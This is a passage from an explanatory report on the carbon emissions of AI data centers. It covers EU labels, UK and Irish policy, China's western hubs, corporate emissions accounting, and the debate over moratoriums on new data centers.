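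That should change with the labels the Commission proposed on September 21, 2026. Parliament and the member states had two months to object. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), operators will show the first labels in 2027, and the rating will cover energy efficiency, waste heat, on-site clean power and whether a site can cut its demand when the grid is strained. The efficiency grades run from A to G and depend on a site's PUE. In the March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), an A required a PUE of 1.15 or less, and a PUE above 1.9 got a G.

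A grade based on PUE is a poor guide to emissions. At the carbon intensities given earlier, a 100-megawatt site in Poland with a PUE of 1.1 would get an A and cause about 320,000 tons of emissions a year, while a site in Sweden with a PUE of 2 would get a G and cause about 7,400 tons. PUE also doesn't measure how much useful work the computers do, so an operator that replaces old servers with efficient ones can get a worse grade if the cooling load doesn't shrink as fast.

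Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, criticized the rating's treatment of green certificates. These certificates let a buyer claim renewable electricity that a wind or hydroelectric plant generated at another time and place, and often the plant would have run anyway.

Binding minimum performance standards for data centres are still some way off. A public consultation on them closes on December 14, and the European Commission plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The supporting study started in early 2026 and runs for 24 months, so the proposal is due before the study ends.

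### The United Kingdom's missing emissions

The British government expected AI data centers to add almost nothing to national emissions. An annex to its 2025 plan for computing estimated that 11.2 gigawatts of AI capacity would emit no more than 142,000 tons of carbon dioxide in 2035. *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* (Gabbatiss, 2026), an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, showed how little carbon dioxide per unit of electricity that implies. At 90 percent of capacity, those sites would use about 88 terawatt-hours a year, so 142,000 tons would come to 1.6 grams per kilowatt-hour. The government's goal for the whole grid in 2030 is 50 grams.

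Gabbatiss then calculated emissions for different shares of gas power, at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The table adds a row for the 50-gram goal:

| Assumption | Electricity (TWh) | Emissions (million tons) | Multiple of the official maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official high case, 11.2 GW | 88 | 0.142 | 1 |
| 11.2 GW, 5 percent gas | 88 | 1.8 | 12 |
| 11.2 GW, grid at 50 grams | 88 | 4.4 | 31 |
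| 11.2 GW, all gas | 88 | 35 | about 250 |
| 21.8 GW, all gas | 172 | 69 | about 480 |

The 21.8 gigawatts is the sum of the 1.8 gigawatts that exist now and 20 gigawatts of projects that the energy regulator, Ofgem, counts as financially committed. Not all of that capacity would serve AI, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the official figure.

"Hundreds of times" is the worst case. It requires gas to supply at least 40 percent of the electricity for 11.2 gigawatts, and the 90 percent load factor is high. At the 58 percent that Guidi and Dominici's team assumed for US sites, every row except the first would fall by about a third. An error of 10 to 30 times looks more likely, which is still very large for a figure meant to show that the problem was negligible. The planning documents for Google's proposed data center at Thurrock, east of London, are enough to show that something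 was wrong, since they give about 570,000 tons a year, four times the official maximum for the whole country.

The government credited its low figure to more efficient AI and a cleaner grid, and wouldn't give Carbon Brief further details. After Carbon Brief asked about it, the department deleted the assessment and wrote that it was updating the model. A spokesperson said the government's "AI growth zones" would steer data centers to areas with access to clean power. In its official plan for meeting Britain's 2035 climate target, the government had noted that emissions projections did not include AI growth, although the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, said the forecast of total electricity demand included new data centers.

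Gabbatiss's calculation leaves out Britain's emissions cap, which matters a lot for the highest estimates. The cap falls to about 50 million tons in 2030 for all power plants and heavy industry combined, and data centers that emitted 35 million tons would use up most of it. Either permit prices would rise until gas power became too expensive for many users, or the government would have to loosen the cap, which seems plausible if ministers regard AI as essential.

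#### Carbon values and planning decisions

British government departments appraise their own policies and public projects using the target-based value described earlier, £241 for a ton emitted in 2020. At that value, the Thurrock site's emissions would cost about £137 million a year. But planning rules don't require a council to make this calculation for a private data center. The developer estimates the emissions, compares them with the national carbon budget, and usually concludes that they are a tiny share of it, as almost any single project's would be. Using a carbon value would at least let planners compare the harm with the cost of avoiding it, for example by requiring the developer to pay for new wind farms.

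### Ireland's conditions for a grid connection

Ireland has the same carbon price as the rest of the EU but a more urgent problem, because data centers used 22 percent of its metered electricity in 2024. From 2021 the grid operator stopped offering most new connections around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, set conditions under which large new sites can connect:

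- The developer has to provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can supply as much power as the data center may draw from the grid. They have to take part in the wholesale electricity market, so the rest of the country can use them too.
- At least 80 percent of the site's yearly electricity has to come from additional renewable plants in Ireland. The developer has about six years after connecting to get there.
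- Operators have to report their emissions and renewable power each year, and grid companies consider whether the local network has room.

For the 100-megawatt example, 80 percent comes to about 505,000 megawatt-hours a year, which would take roughly 200 megawatts of onshore wind. This requirement is much stricter than buying certificates, because the wind farms have to be new. But supply and demand are matched over a whole year, so on a calm day the site still draws on gas plants, including its own. The easiest way to meet the first condition is to build a gas plant, and a backup plant can run for many more hours if electricity prices make it profitable.

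The EU cap limits the climate damage from that, but not the local air pollution. Ireland's rules mainly protect the electricity supply and other customers' bills, which a carbon price doesn't do. The Irish rules resemble what PJM's market monitor wants for the eastern United States, but they also require clean power.

### China's western data centers

China's government plans much more of this itself. Most of the country's internet users and companies are in the east, while the best wind and sunlight are in the west and north, where power lines can't always carry all the power generated. In 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing," which set up eight regional computing hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. The program is meant to send work that can tolerate a short delay, such as training models or storing files, to the west, while services that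 need an instant answer stay closer to their users.

A 2024 plan called for new data centers in the hubs to get more than 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of 2025. The goal matters because the western grids aren't all clean. By the environment ministry's figures for 2022, electricity generation emitted about 0.68 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in Inner Mongolia and about 0.44 in Guangdong, on the south coast. Moving the example data center from Guangdong to Inner Mongolia would raise its emissions from 278,000 to 429,000 tons a year if it used average grid power. If new wind and solar farms supplied 80 percent of its electricity and the grid supplied the rest, the total would be about 86,000 tons.

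Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how companies meet the goal. They mostly use green certificates to show compliance, so a data center can meet the goal on paper and still run on coal power at night. The case for moving west is strongest where a data center uses wind or solar power that the grid would otherwise waste.

Coal still supplies more than half of China's electricity. The IEA estimated in 2025 that coal's share was higher for data centers, about 70 percent, because so many are in the coal-heavy east. Developers started building about 95 gigawatts of new coal plants in 2024, partly to back up wind and solar farms. Power plants already under construction also make it easier for China than for the United States or Europe to supply electricity for AI quickly.

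The carbon price does little to change this. Gui and Dai used a Chinese permit price of $13.50 a ton in their model, and the price fell to around half of that for a time in the autumn of 2025. Free permits weaken the carbon price further. The government gives them to each power plant in proportion to the electricity it generates, up to a benchmark. If the benchmark is 0.80 tons per megawatt-hour and a coal plant emits 0.85, the plant receives 0.80 permits for each extra megawatt-hour a data center uses and has to buy only 0.05, which costs about 70 cents at $13.50 a ton. At the EU's price, with no free permits, the same plant would pay about $76.

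China's carbon market has no waterbed effect either, because the number of permits grows with demand. It rewards plants for burning coal more efficiently but hardly charges anyone for using more coal power. The government plans to introduce absolute caps in 2027, starting with industries whose emissions have levelled off, and to base the system mainly on caps by 2030. Until then, the 80 percent goal limits data centers' emissions more than the carbon price does.

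### Whether stricter rules move data centers elsewhere

A data center that leaves the EU harms the climate more than a comparison of the two grids suggests. When the German site in the example moves to a gas-powered grid in the United States, it frees 252,000 EU permits a year for other European companies to use. The American gas plants emit 252,000 tons a year with no cap to offset them. World emissions therefore rise by the full amount, although the German and American gas plants are equally clean.

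There is little sign that carbon prices cause many such moves. For a one-gigawatt AI site running entirely on gas power, the EU permit price adds about $315 million a year. Writing off the site's $40 billion to $50 billion cost over five years takes about $9 billion a year, so the carbon cost is small next to the cost of a few months' delay. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied multinational companies between 2007 and 2014 and found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had shifted their emissions abroad. That finding is useful but dated, because permits were much cheaper then and factories got many of them free. An AI developer choosing a new site can also go elsewhere more easily than a steelmaker with an existing plant.

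Limits on connections and permits can push data centers into other countries. After Singapore stopped approving data centers in 2019, developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, where capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to several hundred by 2025. Singapore gets nearly all its electricity from gas, while coal supplies more than two fifths of Malaysia's, so the same computing causes roughly 50 percent more carbon dioxide emissions in Johor. Cheap land and power would have drawn some of those projects anyway, but many of them serve customers in Singapore, so the pause probably moved much of the pollution to Johor and increased it.

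A government that wants cleaner AI is more likely to drive projects away with long delays than with a carbon price. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) supports an immediate moratorium on large data centers in Europe. That would protect European grids and neighborhoods, but the Singapore case suggests that some projects would move to places with dirtier power. It is hard to predict how many, because the best alternative locations also have long queues for power.

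### The Antalya pledge

If stricter rules in one place can push data centers to another, an international agreement could help. The nearest thing to one is COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, which Türkiye launched on November 16, 2026, as host of the yearly United Nations climate talks. It had 90 endorsements at launch, from companies, research institutes, campaign groups and nine governments. South Korea was the only large user of AI among the governments, and Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse the pledge, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). China didn't sign, and neither did the United States, which causes most of the emissions from AI-oriented sites.

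Signatories promise to power and build data centers sustainably, manage AI responsibly from design to disposal, support the measurement of its environmental effects, and fund climate uses of AI, especially in poorer countries. Examples include using a larger share of low-emission power and dividing the cost of new transmission lines fairly. Governments can also choose optional commitments in an annex, including to "progressively require" that AI infrastructure run on zero- and low-emission energy and to ask AI providers to disclose their energy use.

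All of this is voluntary and, according to the text, will "create no new obligations." The main text has no target for clean power, emissions or electricity use. It doesn't mention fossil fuels, carbon prices, or whether clean power has to be new and available in the hours when a data center uses it. A company could sign, buy certificates from an old hydroelectric dam, run its servers on gas and still claim to have met its commitments.

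The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, helped launch the pledge. It described the pledge's commitments as measurable and expects yearly reviews at the climate talks through 2030 (ITU, 2026). The pledge invites signatories to take stock of their collective progress, so no individual signatory has to report its own. The World Resources Institute, a research group, asked for more than that in *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026). The disclosure option is the part most likely to matter, if a few governments with large AI markets take it up, because a company that has to report its energy use to sell in one country has the figures ready for all the others. The pledge stays open for signatures until the next talks, at the end of 2027.

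## How AI companies weigh carbon against speed

A company choosing a site for an AI data center mostly compares how soon each place can supply power, what the power costs and how the state will tax the project. Carbon matters less because companies don't pay for their emissions at most US sites. The one-gigawatt site described earlier costs $40 billion to $50 billion to build and equip, and about $880 million a year to power. If $30 billion of that goes to computers, a 6 percent sales tax on them would be $1.8 billion, about as much as two years of electricity. A state that exempts servers from sales tax can therefore be the less expensive choice even if its power costs more. At a social cost of carbon of $190 per metric ton, the site's emissions cause about $610 million in damage a year.

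### What a month of delay costs

SemiAnalysis estimated at the end of 2025 that a gigawatt of AI computing earns a cloud company $10 billion to $12 billion a year in revenue, or about $917 million a month at the midpoint. Delaying a site's opening saves about $73 million a month on electricity, so each month of delay costs roughly $840 million, more than 16 times the carbon damage from a month of running the site. A company could pay 90 percent more than the usual price for electricity for a whole year and still make more money overall if doing so opened the site one month sooner.

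The $840 million figure assumes that the company has already bought the chips and they sit idle. If it can postpone buying them, it also postpones its largest cost, about $750 million a month when spread over five years, and delay costs only the lost profit of about $90 million a month. That lower figure is uncertain because it is a small difference between large numbers, and it falls to about $10 million with revenue at the bottom of the range. Most companies are probably closer to the first case, because they order chips long in advance and their customers can go elsewhere.

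If the site used gas turbines to open a month before clean power arrives, it would emit about 268,000 tons in that month. A carbon price would have to reach about $3,100 a ton to make waiting cheaper if the company already has the chips, and about $340 if it can delay buying them. A price of $190 would probably not change the opening date in either case.

A carbon price could still change the power source. In the earlier example of a utility's choices, power from a new gas plant cost $85 per megawatt-hour and power from wind and solar farms with batteries cost $110. If both are available on the same day, the clean option is cheaper once carbon costs more than about $63 a ton. At $190 a ton, it saves the one-gigawatt site about $450 million a year, or $6.7 billion over 15 years. That would justify waiting eight months for clean power if the only alternative were 15 years of gas.

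Companies can usually avoid choosing between speed and lower emissions by starting with gas turbines and switching later, so a carbon price would mainly affect how long the turbines keep running. Once a company has paid for its turbines, their power costs little more than the fuel, perhaps $35 per megawatt-hour. A carbon price of $190 per ton would raise that to about $111, roughly the cost of new clean power. A price of $50 per ton would raise it only to $55, and the turbines would keep running.

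### Gas turbines on site

The best-known example is in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, filled a disused factory with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. The local utility could supply only about 8 megawatts at first. A new substation brought the site up to 150 megawatts in May 2025. In the meantime, xAI ran gas turbines brought in on trailers.

If xAI ran 150 megawatts of turbines for ten months and the computing was worth what SemiAnalysis estimates, the turbines brought forward about $1.3 billion of revenue, after electricity costs. Small turbines like these emit about 0.55 tons of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so the carbon damage would be about $115 million at a social cost of carbon of $190 per ton. xAI would still have come out far ahead if it had paid a carbon tax at that rate.

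In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, counted 35 turbines at xAI's site, with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts. None had an air pollution permit, because xAI relied on an exemption for equipment that stays less than a year. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines, totaling 247 megawatts, and required pollution controls. The permit runs until January 2, 2027.

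Evidence on the pollution in Memphis is mixed. University of Tennessee researchers found in satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen 79 percent, though the average rose far less. Tests for the city found no pollutant at a dangerous level but didn't measure ozone. The satellite evidence is stronger for the company's second site, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi regulators approved 41 permanent turbines there in March 2026, with a total capacity of about 1,200 megawatts. The NAACP, a civil rights group, has challenged the use of unpermitted turbines in both places.

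Meta is making a similar choice on a larger scale. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports that the company may turn to gas plants when utilities can't deliver electricity fast enough. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas units with more than 5,200 megawatts of combined capacity to serve Meta's data centers. At 70 percent of capacity, they would emit nearly 13 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

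In a 2026 letter, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee asked Meta why it relied mainly on gas at two other sites. The committee noted that some gas projects for data centers plan to capture 90 percent of their carbon. It also noted that leaks of methane, a strong greenhouse gas, can make gas power as harmful to the climate as coal. Meta wants to pay for cleaner gas production elsewhere to offset some of its own methane leaks.

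### Clean power contracts and sites abroad

Companies also sign contracts for clean power. These don't delay a data center, which can run on the grid's existing mix until the new plants open. Meta has contracted for more than 30 gigawatts of nuclear, solar, geothermal and other clean capacity, but less than half is generating. Google signed deals for over 12 gigawatts in 2025 alone, its sustainability chief wrote in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026). Amazon has more than 40 gigawatts, including unfinished projects.

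Nuclear contracts take the longest to deliver electricity. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a reactor that its owner is restarting at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Google has a 200-megawatt contract with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has not yet built a commercial fusion plant. Such contracts help developers borrow money and may greatly benefit the grid in the 2030s, but they can't supply a data center that opens next year.

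Some companies look abroad for power. OpenAI and its partners are building a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, which has no carbon price. Gas, nuclear and solar plants are to supply the site. In India, Amazon has announced $4 billion of power purchase agreements that should add about 2 gigawatts of wind and solar power to a coal-heavy grid, according to *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (Clancy, 2026). Contracts in Asia matter because companies' clean power purchases cover the smallest share of their electricity use there.

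### Two ways to count the same electricity

Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting rules that sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers fuel the company burns itself, scope 2 covers purchased electricity, and scope 3 covers everything else in its supply chain, such as making chips and concrete.

Companies report scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies a site's electricity use by the average carbon intensity of its grid. The market-based method uses the company's contracts, and counts electricity as carbon-free if the company holds certificates for it from wind, solar or other clean plants. A data center that uses 1 million megawatt-hours on a grid that emits 0.37 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour has location-based emissions of 370,000 tons. If the operator has certificates for 900,000 megawatt-hours, its market-based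 emissions are about 37,000 tons. The grid's actual emissions are the same under either method, although if the operator's contract led someone to build a new wind farm, they may be lower than they would otherwise have been.

The table shows how much the method matters for the four largest companies. The first two columns give emissions from purchased electricity, in millions of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. They cover all of each company's operations, including Amazon's warehouses. The third column gives the latest yearly growth in emissions from all three scopes.

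| | Location-based | Market-based | Growth, all scopes | Main climate target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 | 16% | Net zero by 2040 |
| Google, 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 18% | Net zero by 2030 |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 25% | Carbon negative by 2030 |
| Meta, 2024 (growth is for 2025) | 5.97 | 0.001 | 45% | Net zero by 2030, under review |

The electricity figures come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* for Amazon and its report of the same title for Google's parent company, Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* (2025). Amazon, Google and Microsoft together have a location-based total of 49 million tons and a market-based total of about 9 million. At $190 of climate damage per ton, those totals amount to $9.3 billion and $1.8 billion a year.

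Meta's emissions from electricity in 2024 were about 6 million tons by the location-based method and 1,358 tons after counting its energy contracts. For 2025, *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) gives only company-wide totals of 21.7 million tons location-based and 11.9 million after contracts.

Microsoft's figures show how much market-based emissions depend on which certificates a company chooses to count. In February 2025 it stopped buying "spot" certificates, which are short-term purchases not tied to a long-term power contract. These mostly come from existing plants, so buying them adds little clean power. Microsoft's market-based emissions then rose from 0.26 million tons to 2.71 million, while its location-based emissions rose by only 21 percent. S&P Global notes that critics had long called such purchases greenwashing. Microsoft's reported emissions are higher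 because it dropped the practice, but they reflect its power supply more accurately than before.

Clean power purchases also cover much less in some regions than in others. Contracts cut Google's reported electricity emissions by 93 percent in North America and by 16 percent in Asia Pacific. They cut Microsoft's from 6.3 million tons to about 1,200 tons in North America, but only from 3.1 million to 2 million in Asia. Both companies still report that 100 percent of their electricity is renewable, because they total their electricity over the whole year and the whole world and include the renewable share of ordinary grid power.

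The two methods can also count the same clean power twice. A company that buys certificates from a wind farm claims the farm's output, but outside Europe the published grid averages usually include that wind farm, so everyone else's emissions look lower too. Ernst & Young acknowledges this problem in its review for Google's parent.

The same rules could hide much of the effect of Meta's gas plants in Louisiana. Entergy will own the plants, so their emissions count toward Meta's scope 2, and Meta could bring the market-based figure close to zero by buying enough certificates. If Meta burned the gas in its own turbines, the emissions would be scope 1, which certificates can't reduce.

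### Matching clean power by the hour

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's proposed reform would let a certificate count only if the plant generated the power in the same hour that the company used it, on a grid that could have delivered it. Under current rules, a data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts and buys solar power equal to its yearly use has zero market-based emissions. With hourly matching, the solar farm would cover roughly 40 percent of its use, more than the quarter in the simplified example earlier, because real farms also generate at partial power in the morning and evening. The other 526,000 megawatt-hours would cause about 194,000 tons of emissions at the US average rate. In 2024, Google matched 100 percent of its electricity on a yearly count but only 66 percent hour by hour.

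Supporters think the rule would push companies to pay for batteries, nuclear plants and other sources that work at night. Opponents worry that it would raise the cost of buying clean power and lead some companies to buy less. They also point out that carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted. A new solar farm in India might avoid a ton of emissions per megawatt-hour by replacing coal, while one near an American data center might avoid 0.4 tons by replacing gas. An American company couldn't count the Indian farm under the rule. Amazon and Meta belong to a group that wants accounting based on avoided emissions, and Google has favored hourly matching.

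Both sides have a point because they measure different things. Hourly matching better reflects the power a data center uses, while avoided emissions better reflect a contract's effect on emissions. The Protocol is developing separate rules for reporting avoided emissions, which seems better than combining both measures into one number.

The GHG Protocol's first consultation on revising its Scope 2 standard closed in January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, according to STX Group's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 revision* (2026). The GHG Protocol planned a second consultation for later in 2026 and expects to publish the final standard in 2027. Its *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* describes several ways to soften the change, including exemptions for smaller organizations, special treatment for existing contracts and a phase-in over several years. If existing contracts keep their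 current treatment for long, the largest technology companies would benefit most, because they have signed the most of them.

The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate goals, may introduce hourly reporting sooner. Wright (2026) reported in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that the initiative will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour.

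### What happens to the targets

Growth in AI has put all four companies far behind on their climate targets. Meta's executives wrote in November 2026 that they were re-evaluating the 2030 date for net zero and their nearer-term targets. They blamed the speed of AI growth, long waits for grid connections and permits, and slow progress on low-carbon building materials. Google's emissions are more than 80 percent above their 2019 level, according to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, expects the company's emissions to keep rising for years, as McDonnell (2026) reported in *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*.

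Amazon responded with a different kind of target. It aims to cut emissions per megawatt-hour by 65 percent from 2019 to 2030 (Hurst 2026, *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*). This would make its power much cleaner, but the target doesn't limit total emissions. If Amazon's electricity use grows more than 2.9-fold over that period, its electricity emissions could rise even if it meets the goal. Amazon hasn't published the 2019 baseline, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of the cut it has already made.

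### Promises about prices and clean power

In early 2026, several AI companies promised that their data centers wouldn't raise other people's electricity bills. OpenAI said it would pay its own way on energy at its Stargate sites. Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving it. Anthropic went into more detail, promising to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need, add new generation to match their electricity use, and cover any price increases they cause in the meantime. But much of Anthropic's computing runs in data centers owned by cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, where it has less control.

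These promises concern prices more than carbon. A gas plant built for a data center can protect other customers' bills as well as a wind farm can, and may do so sooner. The promises also aren't binding on their own. A household whose bill goes up can't sue Anthropic for breaking its pledge, though a state can write the same commitment into a tariff, as Ohio and Virginia have done in part. Air permits and signed power contracts are also binding, but a company can change a climate target by publishing a new report, as Meta may do.

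Governments are starting to require companies to disclose their emissions and energy use. A California law requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026, and scope 3 from 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic are large enough to qualify. Their scope 3 reports will be more informative, because emissions from electricity at a rented data center usually count as the cloud company's scope 2. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the energy used in training and give that information to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish it.

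Few companies voluntarily publish the energy use of their models. Google measured the median text prompt to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025 and put its emissions at 0.03 grams, using market-based figures. At Google's location-based average for 2025, about 344 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cause about 0.08 grams of emissions. The French developer Mistral published a life-cycle study of one of its models in 2025. That year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain the method. None of these figures covers today's AI agents. Anthropic has published no comparable measurement.

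Microsoft has charged its business units an internal fee on their carbon emissions since 2012. In 2020 the fee was $15 a ton for scopes 1 and 2. At that rate, the fee on all 3.2 million tons from the one-gigawatt site would be about $48 million a year, less than the site would lose in two days of delay.

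## Whether climate costs should slow AI

The one-gigawatt site described earlier might earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year, and generating its power causes about $770 million a year in climate and air pollution damage, or about 7 percent of that amount. People who accept numbers like these still disagree about whether the damage is a reason to build AI more slowly. Some would put a price on carbon and then let AI grow as long as it is profitable, while others would build faster because they expect AI to solve climate change. A growing number want to pause new data centers. Many AI researchers and executives think the pace should depend mainly on safety and economic effects, and only slightly on climate.

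### Pricing carbon and letting AI grow

In *Artificial intelligence underscores the need for carbon pricing*, energyprof argues that officials can't sensibly decide how much energy AI deserves because nobody knows yet how valuable it will be. With a carbon price that reflects the damage from each ton of emissions, they wouldn't have to decide. Each company would pay for the harm it causes, keep the uses of AI that are still worthwhile, and factor the carbon price into its choice of power plants.

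At a carbon price of $190 a ton, the one-gigawatt site would pay about $610 million a year, or 5 to 6 percent of its revenue. That price would therefore end only the uses that are worth barely more to customers than what they pay now.

The DICE-AI results in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* suggest that a price would protect most of AI's gains. The table shows the permanent loss of consumption from the warming that AI adds:

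| | Modest AI growth | Fast AI growth |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy, no help from AI with adaptation | 2.73% | 25.73% |
| Current policy, AI helps with adaptation | 1.59% | 23.24% |
| Optimal carbon tax, no help from AI with adaptation | 0.58% | 2.47% |
| Both | 0.28% | 0.99% |

The tax alone removes about four fifths of the loss in the modest case and nine tenths in the fast case. AI's help with adaptation alone removes about two fifths in the modest case and one tenth in the fast case, and this assumes that AI does help.

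The argument that AI will grow to the right size under a correct carbon price doesn't apply where the price is zero. Hardly anyone pays a correct price, and even energyprof concedes that carbon pricing is hard to pass into law.

A government that can't pass a carbon tax can still copy much of its effect on data centers, for example by requiring new clean power as Ireland does, but it can't easily copy the effect on the rest of the economy. In DICE-AI's modest case, more than half of the emissions that AI adds come from the larger economy. Walsh reports that Sterman and Turliuk therefore want a carbon price that covers the whole economy, along with incentives for efficiency and an end to deforestation.

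### Betting that AI will solve climate change

Several technology leaders have suggested that AI could help solve climate change, which would be a reason not to constrain it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2024 that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace (Fortune, 2024). Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said a month later, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." His reason, according to ITPro, was that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also suggested AI as a possible solution, according to Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026).

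Building data centers before clean power is available can make sense for the climate even if AI is unlikely to cut emissions much. Suppose that running new data centers on gas, instead of waiting a year for clean power, adds 50 million tons of emissions a year for ten years, or 500 million in all. Suppose also that advanced AI could eventually cut the world's emissions from burning fuel by a tenth, or about 3.5 billion tons a year. If building now brings that cut forward by a year, it lowers expected emissions when the chance of achieving the cut is better than one in seven.

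But a year's head start in computing may not bring the cut forward by a year, because inventions spread slowly. If it brings the cut forward by only a month, it saves about 290 million tons, and the bet loses even if success is certain. In the fastest scenario of Charabi's timing study, AI emits more than it saves for almost ten years.

Schmidt's own reasoning also weakens the bet. He expects the world to miss its climate goals because it isn't organized to meet them, and an invention doesn't fix that. Noah Gordon similarly objects in Jacobin that technology may not change politics fast enough. Even if the world misses a goal, further emissions still do harm, because each extra tenth of a degree does more damage than the last, and some of that damage is permanent.

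The people who propose the bet would also receive much of the profit if it succeeded. Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI. Schmidt also co-founded Bolt, a data center company that will start with gas-fired power in West Texas and plans to add renewables and eventually nuclear power, according to Fortune (2026). These interests don't make the forecast wrong, but companies' emissions have so far risen. When Elsayed-Ali (2025) compared such promises with company reports, Google's emissions were 48 percent above their 2019 level. They are now more than 80 percent above it.

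A government can let companies build AI quickly and still charge them for their emissions, since the charge would barely slow them. It should also be wary of its own motives, because in the adaptation trap that Gui and Dai describe, worse climate damage persuades a government to accept AI that runs on fossil power.

### Pausing new data centers

Local opposition led developers to cancel 25 US data center projects in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Blackridge Research's *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection* (2026). Water was the most common concern, raised in more than 40 percent of contested projects, followed by energy demand and electricity rates.

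In 2026 opponents turned to moratoriums, or temporary halts on new data centers. Denver adopted a one-year halt in May, and at least 20 Ohio municipalities have enacted their own (CommercialSearch, *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*). Seattle paused new data centers while it studies their effects (WilmerHale, *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, 2026). By July there were more than 100 local moratoriums (Linklaters, 2026). Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, counted 632 jurisdictions that had taken a concrete step toward a pause by September, but that includes staff studies and proposals that may never pass. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that most local pauses give officials time to write rules and are not outright bans.

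States have moved more slowly, although 14 had considered a moratorium by June, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026):

- **Maine.** The legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 and the legislature sustained the veto. Mills supported a temporary pause but wanted an exemption for a project at a former mill in the town of Jay, according to Office of Governor Mills' *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*.
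- **New York.** Both houses passed a one-year moratorium on certain permits for large data centers on June 4, by 44 to 16 and 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stops state environmental permits for a year for sites that can use 50 megawatts or more. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid. In early December the bill was still on its way to Hochul, as Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*, reported.
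- **Virginia.** State senator Russet Perry has proposed blocking local approvals and state permits for three years from July 2027, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*.
- **Washington.** Governor Bob Ferguson backed tighter regulation this December, while environmental justice advocates asked for a moratorium, as Sundberg (2026), in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, reported.

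State lawmakers mostly object to data centers as physical facilities rather than to AI. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that opposition to AI motivates many activists but is almost absent from state bills. Of the 47 measures enacted by the end of July, 16 put new regulations on data centers and 9 cut existing incentives.

The main federal proposal is different because its sponsors want to slow AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would halt new data centers until national safeguards ensure that AI is safe, that workers share its gains, and that it doesn't raise electricity prices or harm the environment (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). It would also ban exports of AI computing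 equipment to countries without such safeguards. The House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors in June (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Congress had passed no data center law by the end of July.

Outside the United States, pauses on new data centers, like those in Singapore and around Dublin, have mostly come from power shortages. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits*, writes that grid capacity, rather than public sentiment, limits data centers in Europe.

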